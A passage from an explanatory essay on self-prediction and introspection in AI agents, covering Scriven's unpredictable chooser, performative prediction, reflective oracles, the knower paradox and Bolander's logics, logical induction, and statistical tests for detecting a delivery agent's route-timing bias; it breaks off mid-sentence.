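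The theorems also assume unlimited memory. An agent with 1,000 bits of memory and no new input must stop or repeat a state within 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, so in principle one could find out whether it halts, although no computer could run for that long. Lloyd notes that a method may also approximate the answer. Every method must fail sometimes, but better ones can fail less and less often.

### Scriven's unpredictable chooser

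An agent doesn't have to be told a prediction in order to defy it. The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some choices are unpredictable even if the predictor keeps quiet. He imagined a predictor and a chooser who meet these conditions:

- The chooser is rational and has at least two options.
- The chooser gains more from surprising the predictor than the difference in value between the best and the worst option.
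- The chooser knows all the information the predictor is using, and can work out everything that follows from it before the choice is due.

Suppose the information implies a true prediction that the chooser will take option A. The chooser can draw the same conclusion and will then take something else, which contradicts the assumption. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none.

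Scriven thought this went further than the familiar point that announcing a forecast can spoil it. A predictor can normally avoid that problem by keeping the forecast secret, but here no correct forecast exists. He added that the argument applies to computers, since it's easy to program one to try to defy predictions.

One objection is that the chooser is perfectly predictable, because it always does the opposite of what is predicted. Scriven replied that "not option A" carries little information when there are many options. For an agent choosing among 40 routes, ruling out one leaves 39.

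### Lewis and Richardson on computing time

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found a hidden premise in Scriven's argument. The chooser needs enough computing time to repeat the predictor's calculation, and the predictor needs enough time to finish it, since otherwise its failure shows only that it was too slow. Scriven assumed that both could have enough time at once. Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to accept it.

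The premise fails in a simple example. Suppose the module predicts the agent by simulating its whole calculation, which takes 100 steps more than the agent uses. The agent anticipates the module by repeating the module's calculation, which takes 100 steps more than the module uses. If M and A are the numbers of steps available to the module and the agent, both can finish only if

M ≥ A + 100 and A ≥ M + 100.

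Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≥ 200, which is impossible, so the module and the agent can't both finish in time. If the module has 10,000 steps and the agent has 5,000, the module finishes and its prediction comes true, because the agent runs out of steps before it learns the prediction it would defy. If the budgets are reversed, the module runs out first and has to guess. A module that replays itself faces the same kind of impossibility, C ≥ T + C.

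Reversing its answer to allow for the chooser's contrariness doesn't help the predictor. Lewis and Richardson point out that a chooser with enough time will duplicate the final prediction, however many reversals led to it. They also considered a chooser with unlimited computing time, who could always outlast the predictor. But if a chooser can have unlimited time, so can a predictor, and the two would then calculate forever unless the Compatibility Premise is true after all. Lewis and Richardson didn't accept that endless calculation is possible, even in principle.

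They did accept the weaker conclusion that for every predictor there could be some chooser it can't predict, but Scriven wanted a chooser that no possible predictor could predict. Their reply seems right, because if the predictor and the chooser both finished their calculations, the predictor would have reached a false conclusion despite having perfect knowledge and arithmetic.

If an introspection module keeps its verdict secret, an engineer can therefore solve the problem by giving the module more computing time than the agent can use to imitate it. This doesn't work if the module announces its verdict. Lewis and Richardson agree that the contrary agent can then defy the verdict whatever the computing budgets, since reading a message takes hardly any time.

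### Can a prediction arrive before the decision?

A verdict can interfere with a decision only if it arrives in time, and Lloyd showed that no general method can guarantee that it will. He gave each decider a limit of T steps to answer a yes-or-no question, and counted a failure to answer in time as a no. T can grow with the length of the decider's program and of the question. This limit makes the answer always computable, because one can run the program for T steps and see what it does.

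Suppose a method could find any program's answer to any question within T steps. We could then build a program g that takes any program's text, uses the method to find that program's answer when given its own text, and returns the opposite. Reversing a yes or no takes almost no time, so g would also finish within the limit. But given its own text, g would have to return the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So no such method can exist, and every general method must sometimes take longer than the decision it predicts.

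Lloyd's summary is stronger than his proof. He writes that no decider can know in general what she will decide without a process "at least as involved" as the decision itself. The proof shows that each general method is too slow for some decisions, so shortcuts can still work for a particular agent. In Lloyd's own anecdote, he would study the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time and then always order the same half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would. If the delivery agent has taken the bridge for the last 500 parcels to one district, a module can predict the next trip in a single step.

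The limit also concerns the number of steps, and a faster processor can run the same steps in less time. Suppose the module needs 5,000 steps to replay a 1,000-step decision but runs ten times as fast as the agent. It finishes when the agent is halfway through. That removes the delay, but the agent then has 500 steps left to read the verdict and change its mind.

### Verdicts that stay true after the agent reacts

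The contrary agent defeats any module that has to name one route. A module that can report a probability may still be able to give a true report. Let p be the reported probability that the agent will take route A, and let f(p) be the probability that it does so after reading the report. The report is true if f(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of f.

Economists faced this problem long before computer scientists did. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of predictions that influence their own outcomes, traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that a public forecast can still come true if the response to it is continuous, meaning it has no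 jumps.

The proof can be drawn in a square. The horizontal axis is the forecast, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the outcome it causes. A curve drawn from the left side of the square to the right side without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. At any point on that diagonal, the outcome equals the forecast.

Suppose f(p) = 1 − p. An agent told that it will take route A with probability 0.2 then takes it with probability 0.8, and vice versa. The fixed point is 0.5, because 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the module can give the agent an accurate prediction even though this agent is as contrary as the one that made every prediction false.

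Finding the fixed point is a separate problem. The obvious method is to report a number, see how the agent responds, and report that response next time. Starting from 0.2, the module reports 0.8, then 0.2, then 0.8, and never gets closer to the fixed point. An earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the same behaviour, in which the only stable point is 0 but repeated updating alternates between 1 and −1.

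Damping, which means moving only part of the way each time, solves this. If the module moves a quarter of the way from 0.2 towards 0.8, it reaches 0.35. The agent's response to 0.35 is 0.65, and a quarter of that gap takes the module to 0.425. The next values are 0.4625 and 0.48125, so the distance from 0.5 halves with each update. More generally, if f is a straight line with slope s and the module moves a fraction a of the way, each update multiplies the distance from the fixed point by

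1 − a(1 − s).

The updates converge if this number lies between −1 and 1. With s = −1, moving the whole way gives −1, so the reports alternate endlessly, while moving a quarter of the way gives ½, so they converge. A steeper downward slope needs a smaller step. If s is above 1, the agent responds to a change in the report with a larger change in the same direction, and the reports move away from the fixed point however small the step is.

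If the module has a good model of how the agent responds, it can do all the updating on a snapshot, without trying these numbers on real parcels, and report only the final value. But that model has to include how far the agent trusts the module. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) criticizes Grunberg and Modigliani on similar grounds, because their forecaster must know how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose the delivery agent ignores half of the module's reports, and takes route A with probability 0.9 when it does. The response is then 0.95 − 0.5p, and the fixed point is about 0.63. A module that assumes full trust would report 0.5, and the agent would take route A with probability 0.7.

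A fixed point can be true and still be harmful. If an agent believes whatever it hears, then f(p) = p and every report comes true. Suppose an engineer scores the module by its squared error. A report of 0.5 has an expected error of 0.25, because the module can't tell which way each trip will go. The module would get its best score, an error of zero, by reporting that the agent is certain to take the bridge, and this would make the bias permanent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson propose updating the prediction as if the response to it were already settled, so that the system has no incentive to make outcomes easier to predict. The method still leads to fixed points, but which one it reaches depends on chance and the starting value, so it doesn't guarantee a good one.

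### Why close watching can make a mind unstable

In *B-BRAINS*, Minsky warns about an A-brain and a B-brain that watch each other too closely, but he doesn't give a mechanism. The updating rule offers one explanation. There is no loop if B only observes A, but if A also responds to B, each reacts to the other's last reaction, and the result depends on how strongly they react.

Suppose A overreacts, so that each percentage point in B's report moves A by one and a half points the other way. The fixed point is still 0.5. B first reports 0.4, and A responds with 0.65. As B reports each new value, A moves to 0.275, then 0.84, and then 0, because a probability can't go any lower. After that, A alternates between 1 and 0. The initial error of 0.1 has grown until B is certain of one route each time and A takes the other.

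On this reading, "too closely" means that each part responds strongly and immediately to what the other has just done. B could prevent the instability by moving only a quarter of the way at each update, which in this example multiplies the error by 0.375 instead of −1.5. Minsky may also have meant other kinds of instability, since he wrote only that "anything could happen".

### Reflective oracles

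Damping fails when f has no fixed point. Suppose f(p) is 0.9 when p is below 0.5, and 0.1 when p is 0.5 or more. No report can be true, because the agent responds with 0.9 to any report below 0.5 and with 0.1 to any other. Starting from 0.2, direct updating alternates between 0.9 and 0.1. Damped updating gives 0.375, 0.506, 0.405, 0.529, and keeps crossing 0.5 without settling.

Jumps like this are common wherever someone acts on a threshold. Scriven used one to argue against Simon's result. If some of a candidate's supporters switch sides as soon as a poll puts the candidate above 50 per cent, there may be no poll figure that would stay accurate once published. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite state schools in Wisconsin, where pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help, so their actual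 chance jumps at the cutoff. An agent that double-checks a route whenever the module's warning passes a certain level would have a jump too.

A reflective oracle avoids the jump by randomising. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines it as an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. Each question is whether a given program's probability of returning 1 is above a given threshold. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds make everything consistent.

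Fallenstein and colleagues apply this to a program that queries an oracle about whether it will return 1 with a probability above 0.5, and then does the opposite. A definite yes would make it return 0, and a definite no would make it return 1, so either answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly 0.5, the threshold at which the rules allow a random answer.

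The same method works for the agent with the jump. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes, where yes means that the probability of route A is above 0.5. The agent takes route A with probability 0.1 after a yes and 0.9 after a no, so the overall probability of route A is 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q. This equals 0.5 when q = 0.5. On Simon's square, letting the oracle answer with any odds at the threshold adds a vertical line that joins the two ends of the broken curve and crosses the diagonal. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a general proof along these lines, using a fixed-point theorem for functions whose value at a point can be a set.

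Farina and Perdomo reach a similar result for prediction models that learn from data they have influenced. Even when no single model is stable, a random mixture of models can be, however people respond. For the agent with the jump, a module could report 0.49 half the time and 0.5 the other half. The agent would take route A on half of all trips, so the reports would be about right on average. Each report would still be wrong about its own trip, since the agent takes route A nine times in ten after hearing 0.49 and one time in ten after hearing 0.5. The oracle's answers have the same weakness. Randomising restores consistency but gives the agent no useful information.

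No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle for every question. But Fallenstein and colleagues show how to find suitable odds for the oracle's answers by solving a game, provided the list of questions is finite and the programs they concern consult the oracle a limited number of times. A module that faces a few fixed questions about one agent might therefore use this method.

An oracle also allows an idealised agent to predict itself. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment. AIXI itself isn't computable, so it isn't guaranteed to learn to predict its own behaviour. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives a similar agent a reflective oracle so that it can learn to predict its own actions. In one of his examples, a robot cleans up a nuclear site where radiation flips bits in its memory. AIXI would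 keep going back into the worst room, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn that it doesn't do what it plans in that room. But predicting yourself also has a drawback. An agent that can swim but isn't sure it will choose to may never jump into the water and find out. Wyeth has marked as broken his main theorem, on when such an agent would act almost optimally, so these advantages are still largely conjecture.

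### Which remedy suits which verdict?

The simplest remedy is for the module to withhold its verdict until the van has left. By then the agent can't react to it, so an accurate prediction stays accurate. This works only if the agent can't work out the verdict itself, which is why the computing budgets in Lewis and Richardson's argument matter.

Another option is to give verdicts about averages, such as "60 of the next 100 trips will use the bridge". If the agent changes its mind about three trips, the verdict is only slightly wrong. Scriven pointed out that a determined agent can defy averages as easily as single predictions, for instance by using the bridge 40 times. Averages help most when the agent's decisions have different thresholds. If the jump from 0.9 to 0.1 comes at a different point for each parcel, spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7, the share of trips that use the bridge falls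 smoothly as p rises, with a fixed point at 0.5. The slope there is −2, so direct updating would still overshoot, but moving a quarter of the way each time would converge.

| Remedy | What the agent learns before it acts | Does it work if the agent's response jumps? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late verdict | Nothing about this parcel | Yes | No benefit until the next decision |
| Verdict about averages | The likely share of trips on each route | Only if the jumps come at different points | Says little about any one parcel |
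| Damping | A probability that has settled | No | Repeated updates, with steps small enough for the response |
| Randomisation | An answer that may be a coin toss | Yes | Single answers carry little information |

For most faults, a late verdict is best, because finding a bias requires many finished decisions. When the agent needs a warning before it acts, the module can word it so that the agent's reaction doesn't affect whether it is true. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished public predictions from private ones, which the people affected never hear. The module can give the agent its private prediction, labeled as such: "without this message, you would take the bridge". This describes the snapshot, so it stays true even if the agent takes the tunnel.

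## Can an agent hold beliefs about its own beliefs without contradiction?

An agent can hold many beliefs about its own beliefs without contradiction. Contradictions arise if it can form any sentence about its beliefs and also reason about those sentences in every way that seems natural. This matters for declarative modules, which reason from statements about the agent. To diagnose the bridge bias, such a module needs a statement like "the agent believes the bridge route takes 20 minutes, but it takes 26".

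*Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) gives a simple case in which an agent needs beliefs about its own beliefs to do its job. A robot knows where three blocks are. Someone adds a fourth, striped block and asks the robot to put it on the dotted one. The robot should ask where the striped block is, but first it has to notice that its knowledge base, the store of sentences it takes to be true, contains nothing about a striped block.

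### Two ways to write "the agent knows that"

Logicians use the letter K for "the agent knows that", and they can treat it as a modal operator or as a predicate. A modal operator attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, and turns "the bridge is slow" into "the agent knows that the bridge is slow". A predicate attaches to the name of a thing and expresses a property of that thing. Here the things are sentences, so every sentence needs a name, usually a code number. If "the bridge is slow" is sentence 512, then K(512) means that the agent knows that the bridge is slow.

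The difference between a predicate and an operator matters when the module needs to generalise. With a predicate, it can write K(x), where x stands for any sentence, and so it can express "there is a false sentence that the agent believes". An operator has to be followed by a specific sentence. The module could still write "the agent believes the bridge takes 20 minutes, and it doesn't", and a similar statement about the tunnel, but it couldn't state the general claim that covers both.

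In one of Bolander's examples, a software agent called Ole sends two others, Bill and Sue, to look for information about cool jazz. Ole learns from their reports that Bill has visited every site Sue has, and concludes that Bill knows everything Sue knows about it. He therefore questions only Bill and gives Sue another job. Ole needs the predicate because his conclusion covers everything Sue knows on the subject, whatever that is. An introspection module needs it too, because "most of the agent's predictions for the bridge are too low" is also a generalisation about beliefs.

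### The knower paradox

The predicate brings a problem with it. If the agent's theory includes some basic arithmetic, there is a sentence, here called β, that amounts to "the agent does not know this sentence". The construction works much like a quine. The theory can then prove

β ↔ ¬K(β),

which means that β is true exactly when the agent doesn't know it.

Four assumptions about knowledge, each of which looks harmless, now lead to a contradiction:

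- **A1.** Whatever the agent knows is true.
- **A2.** The agent knows that A1 holds.
- **A3.** The agent knows every theorem of basic arithmetic, including the truths of logic.
- **A4.** If the agent knows a sentence, and knows that it implies a second sentence, then it knows the second one too.

Richard Montague, a logician, published this result in 1963. Bolander gives a shorter proof, which in words runs as follows:

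1. Suppose the agent knows β. By A1, β is true. But β is true only if the agent doesn't know it. The supposition contradicts itself, so the agent doesn't know β.
2. This is exactly the condition for β to be true, so β is true.
3. The agent can go through steps 1 and 2 itself. A2 gives it the principle used in step 1, A3 gives it the rules of logic and the fact that β ↔ ¬K(β), and A4 lets it combine them. So the agent knows β.
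4. Step 3 contradicts step 1.

The first two steps are odd but consistent. They show only that there is a truth this agent can't know, though an engineer watching from outside could. The contradiction arises in step 3, because the agent reasons as well as the engineer does. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so a delivery agent that reached step 4 could prove both that the bridge is slow and that it's fast.

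Self-reference can arise by accident, even if nobody would deliberately give a delivery agent a sentence like β. Suppose the robot records its ignorance of the striped block as "for every sentence x that mentions the striped block, I don't know x". This sentence itself mentions the striped block. If the robot knows it, then by A1 it's true, so the robot doesn't know it. This contradiction, unlike the earlier one, doesn't require A2.

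Bolander (2005) explains in *Self-reference and Logic* why self-reference is hard to avoid. He says a language has reflection if its sentences can refer to every sentence of the language. If a language has reflection and one of its sentences is about everything the language can refer to, that sentence must be about itself. A module that generalises about the agent's beliefs, in the language those beliefs are written in, is likely to meet both conditions.

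### Perfect introspection is enough to cause it

Beliefs can be false, so it might seem that an agent with beliefs instead of knowledge could drop A1 and be safe. Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that it would still contradict itself, given some other plausible assumptions, if it believed that its own beliefs were true. (The same kind of self-trust causes trouble when an agent has to trust a successor, because of a result called Löb's theorem.)

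Bolander went further and dropped A2 as well, so his agent doesn't even have to think its beliefs are true. If K now stands for belief, A3 and A4 still lead to a contradiction when combined with these assumptions:

- **A5.** The agent never believes both a sentence and its negation.
- **A6.** If the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- **A7.** If the agent doesn't believe something, it believes that it doesn't.

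Suppose the agent believes β. By A6, it believes that it believes β. It also believes that β implies "I don't believe β", so it believes that it doesn't believe β. A5 rules out holding both beliefs, so the agent can't believe β. But by A7, it then believes that it doesn't believe β. Since this is equivalent to β, it believes β.

This is the result that matters most for an introspection module, because A6 and A7 describe a module that reports the agent's beliefs without error. An agent with such a module, basic arithmetic and ordinary logic would be inconsistent even if it did not claim that its beliefs were true.

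### Bolander's three ways out

About a decade after the thesis, Muehlhauser, in *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*, asked Bolander whether these paradoxes would ever matter to people who build agents. Bolander listed three ways to deal with them:

- Move to a non-classical logic, for example a paraconsistent one, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every other sentence.
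- Weaken the axioms of knowledge, or restrict the sentences they apply to.
- Treat knowledge as a modal operator, so that sentences like β can't be written at all.

A non-classical logic limits the damage, but it also changes the rules for the rest of the agent's reasoning, most of which doesn't involve β. Bolander took the second approach in his thesis. He argued that an agent gains nothing from thinking about β, so an engineer can keep the logic unchanged and not apply the axioms to sentences of that kind. It is hard to specify which sentences those are.

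In 1988, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved that Montague's axioms are consistent if they apply only to "regular" sentences, in which K always comes before a particular regular sentence and never before a variable. But an operator can express all of those sentences too, so the predicate no longer has any advantage. Bolander wanted a larger set of sentences for which the axioms would still be consistent.

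### Finding safe sentences with a graph

He draws a graph with a point for every sentence and arrows from each sentence to the ones its truth depends on. "Not A" and "The agent knows A" each have an arrow to A, and "A and B" has an arrow to each part. A sentence about every x has an arrow to its instance for each possible value of x.

For most sentences, the chain of arrows soon ends. "The robot knows that it doesn't know the black block is on the dotted one" leads to "the robot doesn't know the black block is on the dotted one", then to "the robot knows the black block is on the dotted one", and finally to "the black block is on the dotted one", which is about blocks and has no outgoing arrows. But the arrows from β lead through one of its instances to "the agent knows β" and then back to β, forming a loop that shows β refers to itself.

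If every path comes to an end, nothing in the graph can be paradoxical. One can settle the sentences at the ends of the paths first, then the sentences that point to them, and so on back up. The method therefore has three stages:

1. Choose a set of sentences for the axioms to apply to.
2. Delete the arrow from "the agent knows A" to A for every A outside that set.
3. Check whether any path still goes on forever.

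If none does, the restricted axioms are consistent. The check covers endless paths as well as loops because an endless path can also produce a paradox. The philosopher Stephen Yablo found one in an infinite list of sentences, each of which means "all the later sentences are false". None of them refers to itself, but no assignment of true and false to the list is consistent.

Bolander used the graph to prove that two sets larger than the regular sentences are safe. In "grounded" sentences, K never attaches directly to a variable, except inside a sentence that the agent is said to know. The larger set of "protected" sentences lets K attach to a variable if a condition limits that variable to regular sentences. To prove the protected sentences safe, he first had to remove arrows that make no difference. For example, if A is false, then "A and B" is false whether or not B is true.

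The robot can record its ignorance with the protected sentence "for every sentence x that mentions the striped block and isn't about knowledge, I don't know x". This sentence is about knowledge, so it no longer covers itself. But it still covers "the striped block is either on the floor or not on the floor", which any logical reasoner knows. Bolander therefore limits x to simple statements, such as "the striped block is on the floor", and their negations.

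Under this restriction, the robot can safely reason about "I have no contradictory regular beliefs", but there is no guarantee that it can safely reason about "I have no contradictory beliefs". The restriction can't be relaxed much, because the consistency result fails if the condition may let in all grounded sentences instead of only regular ones. Nobody can settle the matter by finding the largest possible safe set either, because Vann McGee proved in 1992 that no computable list of axioms can capture such a set.

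### Why Bolander moved to modal operators

By the time of the interview, Bolander preferred the third way, partly because modal logics avoid the paradoxes altogether and often need less computation. He had also become interested in how an agent's knowledge changes when something happens, and the logic that best suited this work, dynamic epistemic logic, mostly uses operators.

With operators, knowledge comes in levels: knowledge about the world, knowledge about that knowledge, and so on. No statement can refer to its own level. Bolander told Muehlhauser that people seem to manage with something similar. Children begin to handle second-level knowledge at around age 4 and third-level knowledge at 7 or 8, and even adults rarely go beyond the third or fourth level.

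An agent with a fixed number of reasoning levels can't solve every problem. In the muddy children puzzle, children can see each other's foreheads but not their own, and each has to work out whether their own is muddy from the fact that nobody has spoken up yet. Each extra muddy child adds a level of reasoning about what the others know, so an agent limited to four levels fails when too many children are muddy, though this limit probably wouldn't matter for a delivery agent.

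The loss of generalisations is more serious for an introspection module. Bolander said he had gone "all the way 'down' to propositional modal logic", which has no variables for things or sentences and so can't express "some of my beliefs are false", one of the examples that motivated his thesis. He still thought such statements important and had set them aside to work on something else. His change of mind is therefore weak evidence that an introspection module can do without them.

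### Perlis's objection

Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, argued that modal operators do not by themselves prevent contradictions. Researchers had taken Montague's result as a reason to prefer modal logic, but they were comparing a predicate in an expressive language with an operator in a less expressive one. When both languages have the same means of self-reference, both can produce contradictions.

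The usual modal logics lack substitution, the ability to talk about the result of replacing one expression in a sentence with another. People do this all the time. In Perlis's example, someone explains that they would have understood "John is here" but didn't understand "Mr. Smith is here". Perlis thought any language for common-sense reasoning would need variables for expressions and a way to assert the results of such changes. But the same features make it possible to construct β. Once a modal logic can prove β ↔ ¬Kβ, Montague's argument works as before, because none of its steps depends on whether K is an operator or a predicate.

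Bolander accepted the point in a note to his thesis. Operators can still be useful, since an engineer can choose a language without substitution. But that choice is awkward for an introspection module, because working out what the agent would believe if "distance divided by speed limit" became "distance divided by speed limit, plus six minutes" means reasoning about a substitution.

Perlis also thought that the standard theories go wrong by leaving out time. Suppose an agent has only two beliefs, A and B. If it comes to believe that it has only two beliefs, it then has three, so the new belief is false. "I have at least two beliefs", however, stays true when the agent believes it. An agent can look back on everything it believed a moment ago, but the beliefs it forms by doing so are new and weren't among those it examined. It can therefore have complete beliefs about a snapshot of itself,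 but not about itself at the present moment.

### Beliefs with probabilities

Another way out is to give up the idea that an agent either believes a sentence or doesn't. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues considered an agent that gives a probability to every sentence in an untyped language (one that doesn't sort sentences into levels), including sentences about those same probabilities. They proved that the agent can, without contradiction, be certain that a sentence's probability lies strictly between two numbers whenever it does. The agent can therefore know its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, as long as it doesn't know them exactly. The proof shows that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them.

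*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, introduced an algorithm called a logical inductor. It assigns probabilities to mathematical and logical sentences and revises them each day, while a separate program slowly proves theorems. Each probability is the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence turns out to be true, so a probability of 0.6 means a price of 60 cents. The inductor must set its prices so that no reasonably fast betting program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

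Two of the many consequences of this requirement concern self-knowledge. The introspection theorem covers statements such as "today's probability for this sentence is between 0.5 and 0.7". The inductor's confidence in such a statement is close to 1 if the probability is inside the range by at least a small margin, and close to 0 if it's outside by at least that margin. Both the margin and the error shrink towards zero as the days pass. The theorem guarantees nothing for a probability right at the edge of the range.

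The paradox-resistance theorem covers the counterparts of β, which are sentences that are true exactly when the inductor gives them a probability below some number, such as 0.8, on a certain day. If the inductor priced such a sentence at 60 cents, the sentence would be true, and a trader could buy shares at 60 cents and collect a dollar for each. If the price were 90 cents, the sentence would be false, and a trader could profit by selling shares. Once the inductor has learned the pattern, its prices for these sentences approach 80 cents.

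An inductor that knew its own prices exactly couldn't keep the price at 0.8. The sentence is false at exactly 0.8, so the inductor would have to lower the price to 0, which would make the sentence true. The real inductor knows that its price is very close to 0.8 but not which side of 0.8 it's on, so it has no reason to change the price. A6 and A7 lead to a contradiction because they rule out this uncertainty, and even a small amount of it is enough to prevent one.

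The jump at 0.8 is the same kind of problem that made damping fail and that a reflective oracle avoids by randomising. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid it by requiring each trader's bets to change continuously with the price. A trader can't switch abruptly from buying at 79.99 cents to selling at 80 but must shift gradually, so there is always a price at which the traders' bets balance.

The algorithm needs too much computation to run a delivery van. It works through a list of all possible traders, adds another each day, and searches by brute force for prices that their combined bets can't exploit, which soon becomes too much work for any real computer. The theorems also describe what happens in the long run, without a useful limit on how long that is, so the agent's self-knowledge might not become reliable while the van is still in service. But an engineer can use the main idea without the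 algorithm, by having the module report the agent's confidence as a range and make no claim about cases at the edge.

### What a report of error rates needs

A module that only reports error rates needs much less than this. To report, for example, that 48 of the agent's last 50 predictions for the bridge were too low, it has to generalise about beliefs, so plain modal operators are not enough. But the beliefs it counts are all about journey times, not about what the agent believes. The module can therefore use a predicate under the same kind of restriction as Bolander's protected sentences, with a condition that limits x to predictions about trips. It doesn't need A2 either, because it can count errors without asserting that its own reports are true.

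Contradictions can arise again if the module also counts errors in its own reports. Bolander repeats an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which Jones says that most of Nixon's assertions about Watergate are false, and Nixon says that everything Jones says about Watergate is true. Each statement is ordinary on its own, but together they refer to each other, and whether this produces a contradiction depends on what else Nixon has said.

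The same thing can happen in a log. Suppose it holds nine reports, five of them wrong, and the module adds a tenth: "more than half of the reports in this log are wrong". If the tenth report is right, only five of the ten are wrong, which is not more than half, so it's wrong. If it's wrong, six of the ten are wrong, so it's right. If only three of the first nine had been wrong, the tenth would have been false, and no test on that log would have revealed the problem.

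The module can avoid this by numbering its entries and letting each report cover only entries with lower numbers. Every arrow in the graph then points to an earlier entry, so every path must end by the time it reaches the first entry. The tenth report becomes "more than half of the nine reports before this one are wrong", which is true, and adding it to the log doesn't change that.

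## How does the module tell a systematic error from bad luck?

When 48 of the agent's last 50 bridge predictions were too low, the module can rule out bad luck. If high and low predictions were equally likely, a count this lopsided would occur about once in a trillion sets of 50 trips. Smaller biases are harder to recognise, because a single late parcel looks the same whether the formula is wrong or a lorry has shed its load. To distinguish a bias from bad luck, the module records what the agent expected, compares it with what happened and groups the failures. It then looks for the step that caused them and tests its diagnosis on fresh trips.

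### Recording what the agent expected

The agent should store each prediction before the van leaves. If the module recalculates it later, the formula may have changed.

Even a crude expectation can expose a fault. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) describes a robot in a driving contest that ran into a fence its sensors couldn't detect. It registered no obstacle, so it kept trying to drive forward until its operators shut it down to save the motors. An expectation that driving forward changes the robot's position would have revealed the problem, even though the sensors couldn't detect the fence. Anderson and colleagues argue that a system can monitor its own performance more easily than it can monitor the world, which is too large and changeable to model in full.

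In *Introspective multistrategy learning*, Cox and Ram (1999) sort failures by whether the reasoner had an expectation and whether there was an outcome to compare with it. The right-hand column gives an example of each kind for the delivery agent.

| Failure | Expectation and outcome | In the delivery agent |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The outcome conflicts with the expectation | It predicts 20 minutes and the trip takes 26 |
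| Unexpected success | The reasoner expected to fail but succeeded | It marks a parcel as certain to be late, and the parcel arrives on time |
| Impasse | The reasoner tried to find an answer and couldn't | It finds no route to a new street, but another van gets there |
| Surprise | The reasoner should have made a prediction but didn't even try | It never predicts the return trip, and the van comes back an hour late |
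| False expectation | The reasoner expected an event that never occurred | It waits for a receipt that the customer never signs |

A module that checks only arrival times will detect contradictions and unexpected successes but may miss the rest.

The level of detail also matters. An audit trail records every operation, but Raja and Goel, in *Introspective Self-Explanation in Analytical Agents*, consider this single level of detail too fine for explaining a decision. They propose recording a program's work as tasks and the methods used for them. For the delivery agent, an entry might be "predicted 20 minutes for the bridge", with the distance and speed listed beneath it, instead of thousands of additions and memory reads.

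### A bias of 1.2 minutes

Suppose the queue at the bridge is now much shorter, so the bias is small. Over 400 bridge trips, the van takes an average of 1.2 minutes longer than the agent predicted. The individual errors vary widely, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 6 minutes. The module needs to know how far the average of 400 such errors could stray from zero by chance. This is the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trips:

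6 / √400 = 0.3 minutes.

The average error is 1.2 / 0.3 = 4 standard errors from zero, or z = 4. If the agent had no bias, an average at least that far from zero would occur about once in 16,000 sets of 400 trips.

The module wouldn't have found this bias without grouping the trips. Suppose the agent also made 1,600 trips by other routes and overestimated those by an average of 0.3 minutes. In total, the bridge trips took 480 minutes more than predicted and the others took 480 minutes less, so the average error over all 2,000 trips is zero.

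The more groups the module examines, the more likely it is that one will look biased by chance. Suppose it tests 20 groups for bias, such as rainy days, heavy parcels and trips after lunch, and reports any with z above 1.96 or below −1.96. It will report an unbiased group 5 per cent of the time. If none of the 20 groups is biased and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

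For example, the van might take an average of 1.5 minutes longer than predicted over 80 trips in the rain. With the same standard deviation of 6, the standard error is 0.67 and z is 2.24. If rain were the only group tested, this would suggest a bias, since chance would produce a result at least that extreme only 2.5 per cent of the time. But if the module tests 20 groups without any bias, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will have a result that extreme.

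One way to allow for this is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which gives each test a false alarm rate of 0.25 per cent and a threshold of about z = 3.02. The bridge bias exceeds that threshold and the rain doesn't.

The calculation also assumes that the errors on different trips are independent. Suppose the van made the 400 bridge trips on 100 days, four a day, and each day's traffic caused the same error on all four trips. The module would then have only 100 independent errors, so the standard error would be 0.6 and z would be 2, which is below the threshold.

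Small biases take far more data to detect than large ones. With a standard deviation of 6 minutes and a threshold of 3.02, the module has an even chance of detecting a six-minute bias after about nine independent trips. It needs about 230 trips for a bias of 1.2 minutes and about 3,650 for one of 0.3. A high z is also weak evidence of how much harm the bias does. Underestimating the bridge trip by 1.2 minutes changes the agent's choice only when the agent predicts that another route will take at most 1.2 minutes longer.

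### The optimizer's curse

A large z can mislead the module even when the agent's formula has no bias at all. Suppose the bridge and the tunnel both take exactly 30 minutes. The agent's estimates for each are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 5 minutes. The agent picks whichever route has the lower estimate, and the average of the lower estimate is

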